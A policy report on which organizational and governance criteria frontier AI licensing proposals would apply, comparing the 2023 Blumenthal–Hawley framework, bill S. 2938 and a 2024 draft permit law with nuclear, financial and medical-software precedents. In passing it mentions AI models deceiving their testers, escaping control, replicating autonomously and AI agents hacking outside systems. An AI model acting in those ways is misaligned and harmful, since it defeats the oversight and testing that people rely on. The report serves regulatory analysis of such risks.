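# Organizational and governance criteria in frontier AI licensing proposals

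## What a licence can ask about a company as well as its models

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some of these companies have proposed requiring developers to get a government licence before they build or release their most capable models. A licensing authority could assess only what a model can do, or it could also examine the company, including who runs it, who can stop a launch, and what happened the last time something went wrong. The proposals differ a good deal in how much of the company the authority would examine.

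In 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly argued for licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a convergence since then on a milder approach, in which each developer writes and publishes a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. California enacted such a law in September 2025 and New York followed in December, while stricter state bills failed. In the spring of 2026, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly explored government review of such models before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Licensing remains a proposal, of interest here for what it would require of a company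 before a government gave permission.

A licence, or permit, is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. An authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Registration is a duty to notify an authority, and does not by itself give the authority a power to refuse. An authority that registers developers can ask for the name of a company's safety officer, while a licensing authority can also turn the company away for not having one.

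A licence can apply two kinds of criteria. A model criterion concerns what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a licence might require the model to refuse step-by-step help with making a nerve agent, even when testers try to trick it. An organizational criterion concerns the developer's management, governance, resources, record or culture. For example, a licence might require the developer to have a safety officer who can stop a release, and whom the chief executive can overrule only through a recorded board vote.

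The case for adding organizational criteria is that model tests don't cover all of the risk. A test result holds for one version of a model under the conditions the testers thought to try, and developers keep changing their models afterwards. A good part of the risk also depends on conduct between tests, such as whether anyone reports an odd result or whether a thief could copy the model. The main argument against these criteria is that companies are harder to assess consistently than models. Two competent inspectors may judge the same company differently, whereas two competent testers can run the same test on the same model and compare results.

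### Management, governance and culture

Suppose that an engineer finds, four days before a launch, that a model gives much better advice on breaking into a power grid than last month's tests had suggested. The company's management system is the set of documented procedures, roles and checks by which it carries out its duties. It covers whether there is a written procedure for such a finding, someone assigned to rerun the test, and a log to record the outcome. Governance covers who may postpone the launch, who can object, and to whom they all answer. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work. It affects whether the engineer reports the finding or keeps quiet because the last person to delay a launch saw their career suffer.

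A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Excellent procedures are of little use if the only person who can act on them is someone whose bonus depends on the launch date. So a proposal that requires "risk management" does not necessarily cover governance or culture.

Judging a company also takes different evidence from judging its models. Documents such as procedures, organization charts, board minutes and budgets can show that a management system exists and who formally holds which power. They are poor evidence of culture, since any company can write a good policy on raising concerns. Interviews reveal more because they let an inspector compare what the directors believe with what the staff do. In Great Britain, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites, ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 36* (April 2026 issue), has them question the board, managers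 and the workforce, and includes a table of which topics to raise with whom. One topic for the board is whether it would delay a programme if the organization proved unable to do the work. The guide also warns that a filled post proves little until the inspector has confirmed that its holder can do the job.

Staff surveys, especially anonymous ones, come closest to measuring a company's culture. Their weakness in a licensing process is that managers and staff know a bad score could lose the company its licence. Incident records (logs of failures and near misses, with the time taken to fix each) are relevant to all three matters and are harder to prepare specially for an assessment. But they are easy to misread, because a short log may mean either that little goes wrong or that nobody records it. An inspector would want to compare the log with the interviews before drawing conclusions.

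### Organizational tests in other licensing systems

Regulators in other industries have assessed companies themselves for decades. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides who may build and run civilian reactors. Under *§ 50.40 Common standards*, a regulation that goes back to 1956, the NRC considers whether an applicant for a construction permit or operating licence is "technically and financially qualified". The regulation does not define technical qualification any further. The parallel rule for storing spent fuel, *§ 72.40 Issuance of license*, is slightly more specific and requires the applicant to be qualified by training and experience, but neither rule mentions organizational culture.

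The Commission dealt with culture separately, in a policy statement it cannot enforce, the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). The statement defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from a collective commitment to put safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits, including leaders who show that commitment in their decisions, staff who can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and a questioning attitude. The Commission cites the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and later American incidents in which weak culture was an underlying cause or made matters worse, including one where security officers slept in a "ready room" while on shift. The statement covers applicants as well as licence holders, but the NRC did not write the traits for use in inspections and leaves the monitoring of values to the companies. It does monitor their performance,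 which may reveal underlying problems, and in 2006 it revised its oversight of operating reactors to take fuller account of safety culture, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page. The Commission could have begun making a binding rule in 2011, but it judged a policy statement the better way to engage an industry that ranges from hospitals to power stations. An AI law that made good safety culture a condition of the licence would therefore go further than American nuclear regulation does.

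British nuclear site licences regulate how the licensee is organized. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains, and Licence Condition 36 concerns organizational capability. The licensee must maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify such changes by their safety significance, and document why each proposed change is safe. ONR can order the company to halt a reorganization, which may then resume only with ONR's consent. According to the ONR guide, the condition extends to corporate headquarters and to changes in board membership. Breach of a licence condition is an offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, an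 older text from the Health and Safety Executive. ONR also assesses applicants' organizational capability before granting a licence. For the Hinkley Point C power station, ONR's *LC36 organisational capability* records that ONR spent three years in dialogue with the applicant, NNB GenCo, and accepted that its arrangements had the essential elements. That dialogue concerned one applicant's compliance with one condition, and three years is a long time in AI development.

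UK financial regulators test a firm's character as well as its competence. A firm that wants permission to carry on regulated business must be "a fit and proper person", in the words of the statutory paragraph headed *Suitability*. *COND 2.5 Suitability*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists about twenty considerations that the regulator may take into account. They include the firm's openness with regulators, its convictions and past investigations, whether its governing body has the skills to control the business and, where appropriate, non-executive members, and whether its hiring procedures aim at honest staff. For individual managers, the FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* puts honesty, competence and financial soundness first, without claiming to give a definitive list. Regulators approve the most senior people before they start, while firms certify other staff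 in influential roles every year. On 22 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the FCA and its sister body, the Prudential Regulation Authority, proposed to abolish the annual certification and to accept notification in place of prior approval for certain senior posts. The change needs legislation first. Notification would move those posts from something like a licence towards something like registration. The regulators want to reduce the burden on firms, which they expect the reforms to cut by about £2 billion over ten years.

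The closest precedent for a software company comes from medicine. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot in which it would appraise developers of medical software so that it could review each product more lightly. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports the results from nine participants. The appraisals covered twelve elements, from leadership, people and transparency to risk management, testing and the handling of outsourced work. FDA staff also collected 250 performance indicators and metrics and sorted the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (the withdrawal of a faulty update). They learned more from figures on how a company's processes performed over time than from written procedures alone. The nine categories describe the behaviour of the software and the service around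 it, and none would show whether an employee could object to a release and be heard.

The Pre-Cert pilot ended in September 2022, mainly because the FDA lacked legal authority. It could not compel participants to supply anything that existing statute did not already require. A federal paperwork law restricts agencies' ability to ask ten or more people the same questions, so the pilot was limited to nine participants. The FDA could also try the method on only one type of application, the "De Novo" route for new kinds of device, and few products qualified. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who felt vindicated after warning at the start that the FDA lacked the authority. A new statute could fix all of these problems, but two other findings would still stand. The first appraisals had no criteria fixed in advance, and their results were not specific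 enough to support a regulatory decision. The FDA also found that appraising the company could not replace reviewing each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity across moderate-risk devices, let alone riskier or novel ones. Pre-Cert is therefore decent evidence that a regulator can learn something useful about a software developer, but it does not support dropping product tests. It also did not establish that well-run companies make safer software, which the FDA assumed.

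### Five questions for any proposal

Five questions apply to every AI licensing proposal, and their answers determine whether the word "governance" in a bill would have any effect.

1. Does the proposal name the organizational matter? A duty to be "qualified" may or may not extend to culture. In American nuclear regulation it takes a separate document to get there.
2. What must the developer have? The answer may be a thing that one can point to, such as non-executive members on the board, or a standard, such as "adequate" staff. A standard leaves somebody the job of deciding how much is enough.
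3. What evidence counts? If the text gives no answer, applicants can be expected to send documents, which are the cheapest evidence to produce and the weakest on culture.
4. Who judges? It could be a public agency, the company itself (as with certified staff in British finance) or an independent verification organization, meaning a private auditor that the government has approved to check compliance. The FDA left room for accredited third parties in any successor to its pilot.
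5. What follows a failure? The authority might refuse the licence, attach a condition, impose a fine, order a halt or withdraw permission. Under the NRC's policy statement the failure has no legal consequence at all.

The answers need to fit together. If a law allowed a licence to be refused for poor safety culture but set no standard, specified no evidence and named no one to judge it, an applicant could not prepare for the decision and a court could hardly review it. The opposite defect is a careful description of good practice with no way to enforce it, and the NRC's nine traits come close to that. Of the precedents, Licence Condition 36 best answers all five questions, although many of its answers are in ONR's guidance and few are in the condition itself.

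### Three kinds of silence

Many proposals leave at least one of the five questions unanswered, and how much an omission matters depends on the reason for it.

A proposal might not mention the matter, perhaps because the drafters never considered it or because they thought a broader phrase covered it. Readers can't tell which from the text alone.

A proposal may also leave organizational criteria to a future agency, giving it the power to set them and an instruction to write standards later. This is a respectable practice. Parliament did much the same when it enacted the words "fit and proper" with a short list of factors and left the detail to regulators. But the FCA has published how it interprets those words, while an AI licensing agency that does not yet exist has published nothing, so its criteria could turn out to be strict or nearly empty.

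The third possibility is deliberate exclusion, but claiming it requires evidence. That evidence may be in the text, as when the NRC declared that its traits were not for inspection, or in the drafting history. CSIS traces an example from a related subject, the duty to have outside experts evaluate a model. California's legislators added that duty to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York's legislators also started with the duty and later dropped it. Someone who read only the final laws could mistake its absence for an oversight.

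How much an omission reveals also depends on the document's length. A one-page framework has room for only a few headings, so if it leaves out, say, the composition of a board, that reveals little about what its authors would accept in a statute. A full bill, with definitions, procedures and penalties, has room for such details, so an omission there is better evidence, though not proof, that the drafters did not want the matter included or did not think of it.

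### The proposals by date

The main proposals, together with later texts that took up parts of the idea, run as follows.

- May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, urges a US Senate subcommittee to create a licensing agency for the most capable models.
- July 2023: Markus Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing, alongside safety standards, in the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a one-page framework for an American AI law, with an independent body to issue licences.
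- April 2024: the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, releases its draft of the Responsible Advanced AI Act, which would require permits.
- June 2025: Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the case for entity-based regulation, that is, rules triggered by features of the company and addressed to its conduct as a whole.
- September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would bar the deployment of advanced AI systems outside a federal evaluation programme.

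## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework: four required programmes and a power to audit

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, published their one-page framework on 7 September 2023, when they were chair and ranking member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The page has five headings, and the version from Blumenthal's office covers licensing in one paragraph of five sentences. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's client note, reports that at a hearing five days after publication, Blumenthal disclaimed any "pride of ownership" for himself and Hawley and said they wanted detailed comments.

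The page had room for only a few licence conditions, and the four that the senators chose all concern what the company does.

### Who must register, and with what information

The framework requires companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It does not define "sophisticated" or set a threshold for size or computing power, so a firm of eight people that sells face-matching software to shops would need the same four programmes as OpenAI. A risk department that is reasonable for OpenAI would be absurd for the small firm, so a common standard would have to be very low or very flexible.

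The heading refers to a licensing regime, but the opening sentence requires only registration, and no sentence makes it unlawful to develop or release a model without a licence. Readers have inferred a licence requirement. Crowell & Moring take the text to mean that companies must register and then pursue a licence. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) goes slightly further, describing companies as applying for and receiving a licence when they develop an advanced model. This reading is sensible because the paragraph later mentions licensing requirements and applicants, but it leaves open whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it.

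It is also unclear whether companies or individual models would be licensed. The Center for AI Policy refers to licences for models, while AGORA's summary describes a licensing regime for developers. If companies were licensed, the oversight body might examine each one only when it first applied and at renewal. If each model needed a licence, a developer would have to apply again for every major release, and the body could check each time whether the developer's management had changed.

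Applicants would have to register "information about AI models", but the framework does not specify what information. The best indication is in its transparency section, which would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and companies that deploy it. The oversight body would also run a public database of models and systems. Nothing in the framework requires a company to register its directors, its owners or the person responsible for safety.

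### The four programmes

The licence would depend on developers "maintaining" programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Taken literally, this requires a developer to have a testing programme but does not require its models to pass any test. A developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent would still meet the condition if it had a programme to test for this. The senators presumably did not intend this, but their text makes the licence depend on the developer's management system. It does not address who may stop a release or whether staff feel able to object.

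Risk management is the broadest of the four programmes and the most clearly organizational. If one company has thirty risk specialists who report to the board and another has a twelve-page policy that a product manager updates each year, both have a risk management programme, and the framework contains no standard for finding the second inadequate. A strict regulator could argue that managing a risk includes deciding who may accept it, which would make governance part of the requirement, but a more lenient regulator could accept the policy document.

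Pre-deployment testing is an activity of the company, although the model is what gets tested. The paragraph does not specify who runs the tests, which dangers they cover or how long before release they must finish. A testing programme would help produce a finding like the engineer's about the power grid, but the condition would not require anyone to read that finding before the launch or give anyone the power to postpone it.

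The word "governance" appears on the page only in the phrase "data governance", which normally refers to control over data, such as where training data came from and who has access to it. This counts as organizational because it involves procedures and roles, but it has little to do with how the company itself is governed. A company could have excellent control of its data and still have a chief executive whom nobody could overrule.

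The page gives slightly more detail on adverse incident reporting, because it calls for a public database showing when significant adverse incidents occur and when AI failures cause harm. It does not define an adverse incident, set a reporting deadline or mention near misses. Reporting also depends on safety culture more than the other programmes do, since a report usually begins with an employee who notices something and mentions it. The framework does not protect that employee, and a public database gives managers a reason to prefer that no report is written.

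The framework does not list any evidence that an applicant must supply about any of the four programmes. The oversight body would presumably judge them, but there is no rule for its decision, so it is unclear whether a strong testing programme could make up for weak incident reporting. A licence "conditioned on" four programmes presumably isn't available to a company that lacks one, and the word "maintaining" implies that the duty continues after the licence is granted. The framework contains no ground for refusing a licence because a programme is poor, and no procedure for withdrawing one. It does provide for enforcement by the oversight body and for private lawsuits, but these apply when a model breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes other harm, so bad management that has not yet led to harm would not trigger them.

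The framework therefore mentions organizational matters but provides very little detail about them. Nor does it expressly instruct the oversight body to write standards that would supply the detail. However, the licensing requirements "should include" the items mentioned, so Congress could have added others, such as a safety officer with power to stop a release, without contradicting the framework.

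### Auditing the company or its paperwork

The oversight body would have authority "to conduct audits of companies seeking licenses". It is unclear whether these audits would examine the company itself.

The wording favours a broad reading of the audit power. It covers audits of companies, although the senators had mentioned models in the previous sentence and could have written "audits of models". The licence conditions also support this reading. An auditor cannot tell from a model whether its developer maintains an incident reporting programme, and would have to talk to the people who are supposed to use the programme to find out whether it works.

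The argument for a narrow power is that an auditor checks something against a set of requirements, and the only requirements here are the registered model information and the four programmes. On that view, the auditor would confirm that the information is accurate and that the programmes exist, and perhaps run some tests on the model. AGORA's summary fits this view fairly well, as it pairs risk management with "compliance with oversight audits" and includes no wider assessment of the developer.

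The wide reading better describes what auditors could investigate, while the narrow reading better describes what they could do with their findings. Suppose an auditor learned from interviews that engineers at an AI company were afraid to report bad test results. The text would not prevent the auditor from asking about this. But the oversight body could refuse a licence over it only by arguing that fear of reporting made the risk management or incident reporting programme inadequate, and it would have no standard of adequacy to cite. The text also gives auditors no right to interview staff or see board minutes, so a company could contest both demands.

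The audit power has two further limits. The body would have the authority to audit but no duty to, so it could issue a licence without visiting the applicant. The power also covers companies "seeking" licences. Read strictly, this means the power ends once a company has its licence, which would make it difficult to check that the programmes are still running.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified at the September 2023 hearing, doubted that audits deserve so much weight. He put audits, assessments and certifications among the "half-measures" that give lawmakers the illusion of having done enough, Crowell & Moring report. He did not dismiss procedural rules altogether, but he objected that lawmakers who begin with guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist. A better audit of the developer would not meet that objection, because even a well-run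 company can build a system that should not exist. He wanted substantive limits on abuses of power.

The paragraph ends by requiring that "personnel" be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules to reduce "capture and revolving door concerns", which is its only explicit requirement about integrity. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the revolving door is the movement of staff between the two. The requirement therefore applies to the oversight body's staff. It would stop an official from licensing a company in which she held shares, but it would not affect a company's safety manager whose bonus depended on the launch date. British financial regulators, by contrast, assess the honesty of a firm's managers before they let it operate.

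### What early readers found missing

The Center for AI Policy, which published its response on 24 October 2023, supported the licensing idea strongly and wanted more precision. It proposed technical thresholds for coverage, to be adjusted as algorithms became more efficient, and a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection software. It then named three topics that deserved particular attention in licensing:

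- technical safeguards, including how well they work and where they fail
- information security, including what the developer plans to share, with whom, and how it keeps others out
- assessments of dangerous capabilities, such as writing malware, designing bioweapons, replicating autonomously and deceiving people strategically

Information security comes closest to an organizational criterion, because protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft depends on staff and procedures. The Center also wanted regulators to understand how a developer had looked for dangers. But it did not ask for conditions on management structure, board powers or safety culture, although its own draft law of April 2024 provides for scoring the applicant.

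The Center also wanted developers to pay for damage above $100 million without any proof of negligence, because AI changes so fast that a specific standard of care may be obsolete within a few years. If so, a detailed legal standard for pre-deployment testing would also become outdated, and the framework's vagueness about testing looks more defensible. The argument is weaker for organizational criteria, because the question of who can stop a release after a bad test result stays the same even if the tests a developer should run change with every generation of models.

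The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gave a shorter response. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that a new agency might be needed to "license AI software", but in its comments on the framework CSET discussed licensing firms instead. It argued that policymakers must first define the safety, responsibility and harm they want these firms to address, and offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms, as a starting point. "Responsibility" could become a criterion for how a company is run, but CSET did not develop it that way. A catalogue of harms would help most with the undefined term "adverse incident".

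Neither organization asked for the organizational criteria that the framework lacked. Both concentrated on which systems to cover and which dangers to look for. That focus is understandable, because a regulator needs to answer those questions before it can judge whether a company manages the dangers well.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two years later, on 29 September 2025, Hawley introduced a full bill, S. 2938, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) replaces the independent oversight body with an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Department of Energy. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

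The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Facial recognition and other high-risk uses no longer bring a system under the bill by themselves. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size for commercial use. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

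Covered developers would have two duties. They must take part in the programme, and they must give the department, on request, the materials and information it needs to run it. The bill lists what this may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights or other adjustable parameters
- the interface engine or other implementation of the system
- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects

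Every item on the list concerns the system. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, likewise describes what developers must submit as "product information". The department might try to get more, since the list is only illustrative. One of the programme's tasks is to recommend containment protocols and contingency plans, and knowing who in the company can shut a system down would help with that. But even if the department obtained an organization chart this way, no condition in the bill would depend on its contents.

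A developer that has not met both duties may not release, sell or otherwise provide access to the system outside its own custody. Anyone who breaches either duty or the ban faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum, so a year of violation would cost at least $365 million. A developer could be fined for withholding information even about a model that it used only internally.

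The department would test systems with expert red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of human control. It would then give each developer a formal report. The bill sets no safety criteria for models to meet and requires no decision to approve their release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a ban on release until a model meets "required safety criteria". A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) is more accurate in finding no actual regulatory oversight in the bill, though it calls the duty to supply information, with its penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme". The department might have some practical power to delay a launch,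 because the bill sets no deadline for finishing tests and does not define when a developer has "participated", but this is much weaker than a power to refuse a licence.

The changes since 2023 run as follows.

| Matter | Framework of 2023 | Bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Developer maintains a programme | No duty |
| Testing | Developer maintains a pre-deployment programme | Energy Department tests the system |
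| Data | Developer maintains a data governance programme | Developer hands over training data on request |
| Incidents | Developer maintains a reporting programme | No reporting duty, though the bill defines "adverse AI incident" |
| Outside scrutiny | Oversight body may audit companies seeking licences | Third-party assessments and blind model evaluations, where feasible |
| Conflicts of interest | Strong rules for the oversight body's personnel | No rule |
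| Licence | Conditional on the four programmes | A topic for later recommendations |

The bill includes none of the framework's four organizational conditions. It does require developers to cooperate with the department, which concerns the company's conduct, and the Financial Conduct Authority counts openness with regulators in a firm's favour. But a secretive, badly managed developer could comply by handing over its weights on time. The bill has fifteen definitions, so the senators had room to include the sentence on risk management they had already written. It is unclear why they dropped it, though the bill's stated purpose is to gather empirical data for Congress before it decides how to regulate.

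The bill leaves licensing for later consideration. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, and update it every year. Those requirements could include organizational criteria, but the recommendations must be "specifically informed by testing and evaluation data". Testing may reveal that a model deceives its testers, but it won't show how a company is organized, such as whether the head of safety reports to the head of sales. Unless the department collected evidence about companies on its own initiative, its plan would probably favour criteria about models. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", although the bill sets no conditions on how the current owners of AI development manage it.

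### The bill at the end of 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. In June 2026 a bill tracker, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, still listed the referral as the latest action. A broad draft AI bill that Senator Blackburn's office published in 2026 repeats two section headings from S. 2938 almost word for word, so it may incorporate parts of the earlier bill.

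In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a different measure. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). That proof could cover how a company manages risk, which would bring the measure closer to the 2023 framework than S. 2938 is, but Reuters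 could not establish what would count as reasonable. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that those talks had also stalled by 29 September.

In October, Hawley then joined the Democratic senator Chris Murphy in announcing a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy as saying that company heads must develop responsibly "or face prison time". The threat of prison would give executives a personal reason to care about safety, but a court would consider their conduct only after something had gone wrong, whereas a licensing authority could do so before a release.

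The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several frontier safety bills likely to matter in that Congress, and S. 2938 is not among them. There is no report of a committee vote on the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

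## The Responsible Advanced AI Act draft: scoring the applicant

Seven months after the senators published their one-page framework, the Center for AI Policy released a complete draft law with permits, judges, appeals and prison sentences. The center's *Release* (2024) of 9 April describes the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act as model legislation, a text for legislators to adopt or borrow from. A forum post from the same week, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a report by the news service Politico Pro that the draft was "so far without any congressional sponsors". No member of Congress ever introduced it. The draft is still of interest because officials would have scored the applicant itself, including its reputation, before granting a permit.

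The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March, matches the draft to "Line of Effort 4" of Gladstone AI's 284-page action plan. The company had studied the risks of advanced AI for the US State Department. The Center praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, non-profit groups and AI laboratories, but said it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion. The page does not indicate whether the idea of scoring an applicant's reputation came from Gladstone or the Center.

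Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports most of the draft's core ideas, reviews it section by section in *RTFB*. He quotes some clauses, paraphrases others, and skips what he took for boilerplate. For most of the permit process, this report relies on his paraphrase instead of the draft's text.

### From concern tier to permit

The draft would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, headed by a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee. Its senior staff could not own AI-related stocks, have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules are much fuller than the conflict-of-interest sentence in the 2023 framework. But they would make it harder for the agency to judge companies, because people who recently worked at a frontier developer know best how one is run. Mowshowitz worries about the revolving door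 but suspects these rules are too harsh.

A developer would first have to determine its model's tier of concern. Tier 1 covers systems unlikely to pose major security risks, initially those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, and they need no permit. Tier 2 covers systems above that figure with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. Their developers must register a training plan in advance, stating who is training the system, why, where, and the maximum computing power they will use. They must then test the system every month. If it reaches 80% on any of certain benchmarks, it counts as high-concern, and they must report the result and stop training. The Tier 2 threshold is a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, but Tier 2 developers only have to register and test, and the draft does not score how they are run.

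Permits begin at Tier 3, for systems that have at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or that are at or very near the frontier. Suppose that a company wants to build such a model and sell access to it. It needs four permits:

- a hardware permit for a specific collection of computing equipment
- a training permit for a specific system, with its features declared in advance
- a permit to possess that system's weights
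- a deployment permit for the final version and a specific set of users

A substantial change to the equipment, the model or the user base requires a new application. A grandfather clause exempts existing systems. A fast-track form of less than two pages is available for uses such as fraud detection, weather forecasting and self-driving cars, much as the Center had proposed in its comments on the 2023 framework.

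The permits cover equipment and models, a point the senators had left unclear, so a company is assessed again each time it applies. The drawback is the amount of paperwork. Mowshowitz accepts the reasons for separate permits, but he doubts that a government agency would approve trivial changes quickly while scrutinizing dangerous ones.

Above Tier 3, the agency would define a category of "extremely high-concern" systems within 12 months of enactment and set deployment requirements for them within 30 months. The considerations listed for this category all concern the system rather than the company. They include whether the developer has mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. This makes some sense, because good management can't substitute for knowing that a sufficiently dangerous system is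 safe.

### The factors in section 8(f)

Section 8(e) instructs the agency to write rules for scoring applications and for deciding what it takes to get approval. It may require precautions such as third-party audits, penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into the company's systems), limits on computing power and liability insurance. If it decides not to require one of the listed precautions, it must explain why. Section 8(f) then sets out scoring factors that do not belong to any single permit. Mowshowitz reports four, and since he introduces them with "things like", there may be others:

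- the plan for securing liability insurance or otherwise mitigating risks
- the plan for detecting and reporting incidents
- the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities"
- the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to successfully execute the plans" it submits under the next four subsections

The insurance factor scores a plan, but it could also lead an insurer to assess the company. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has its own reasons to find out who can stop a release, and it can raise the premium if it finds the arrangements inadequate. The agency would benefit from that scrutiny only if it asked to see the insurer's findings.

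The incident factor goes further than the 2023 framework because judges can score a good plan above a poor one, though they would still be scoring only the written plan.

Forecasting is the factor that most clearly requires a track record. Suppose one company predicted that its last model would complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completed 43%. Another company predicted 10% and got 60%. The first company seems to understand what it is building, while the second had a model far more dangerous than its precautions were designed for. Forecasting is one of the few organizational criteria that two assessors could apply to the same numbers and reach the same result. But a company could game it by choosing easy things to predict, and a new company has no past predictions to show.

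The last factor covers four different qualities. "Resources" resembles the financial qualification that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires of reactor applicants, and accounts and staff lists can establish most of it. "Abilities" resembles the Commission's technical qualification and is just as vague. "Reputation" might mean a record of keeping safety commitments or the chief executive's standing in Washington. "Willingness" comes closest to safety culture, because some of the plans would be very expensive to carry out, such as halting a training run. The best evidence of willingness is probably that the company has already delayed something valuable for safety reasons, which is much stronger evidence than a signed promise.

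All four qualities relate to carrying out the submitted plans, which limits what the judges may consider. They could mark a company down because its chief executive is likely to overrule a halt that the training plan requires. They would find it harder to mark the company down for a weak board if they could not connect the board to any of the plans. The draft leaves the judges to make that connection, though it would usually be easy because most mistakes a board might make about safety affect at least one plan.

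### Plans, models and people

Subsections 8(g) to 8(j) contain the factors specific to each permit. Most score the developer's plans, and the rest score the system itself, as the following division of Mowshowitz's list shows.

| Permit | Plans and procedures | The system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 8(g) | Customer checks and controls; cybersecurity; protection against physical theft | None |
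| Model weights, 8(h) | Knowing customers' real identities; preventing theft; limiting access to permit holders | How dangerous the weights are |
| Training, 8(i) | Response to unexpected capabilities, including a possible full halt; who receives which information and when; budget for computing power and schedule; preventing escape; detecting unauthorized access | Maximum intended capabilities; explanation of why these are safe; a theory predicting how capabilities will develop |
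| Deployment, 8(j) | Traceability; preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws; keeping later modifications from adding risk; monitoring and shutdown | Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned"; danger that it could advance AI or spread by itself; catastrophic risks such as bioweapons |

Most of the middle column concerns what a company's management system covers. The training factors come closest to governance. One is a plan for who gets what information, inside the company and in government, as training proceeds. It should specify who hears about a finding like the engineer's about the power grid, and how soon. Another, the plan for unexpected capabilities, should specify what happens next. The two plans are much more specific than the 2023 framework's "risk management". As Mowshowitz describes them, however, neither requires the company to give the power to halt training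 to someone independent of the people who want the model finished.

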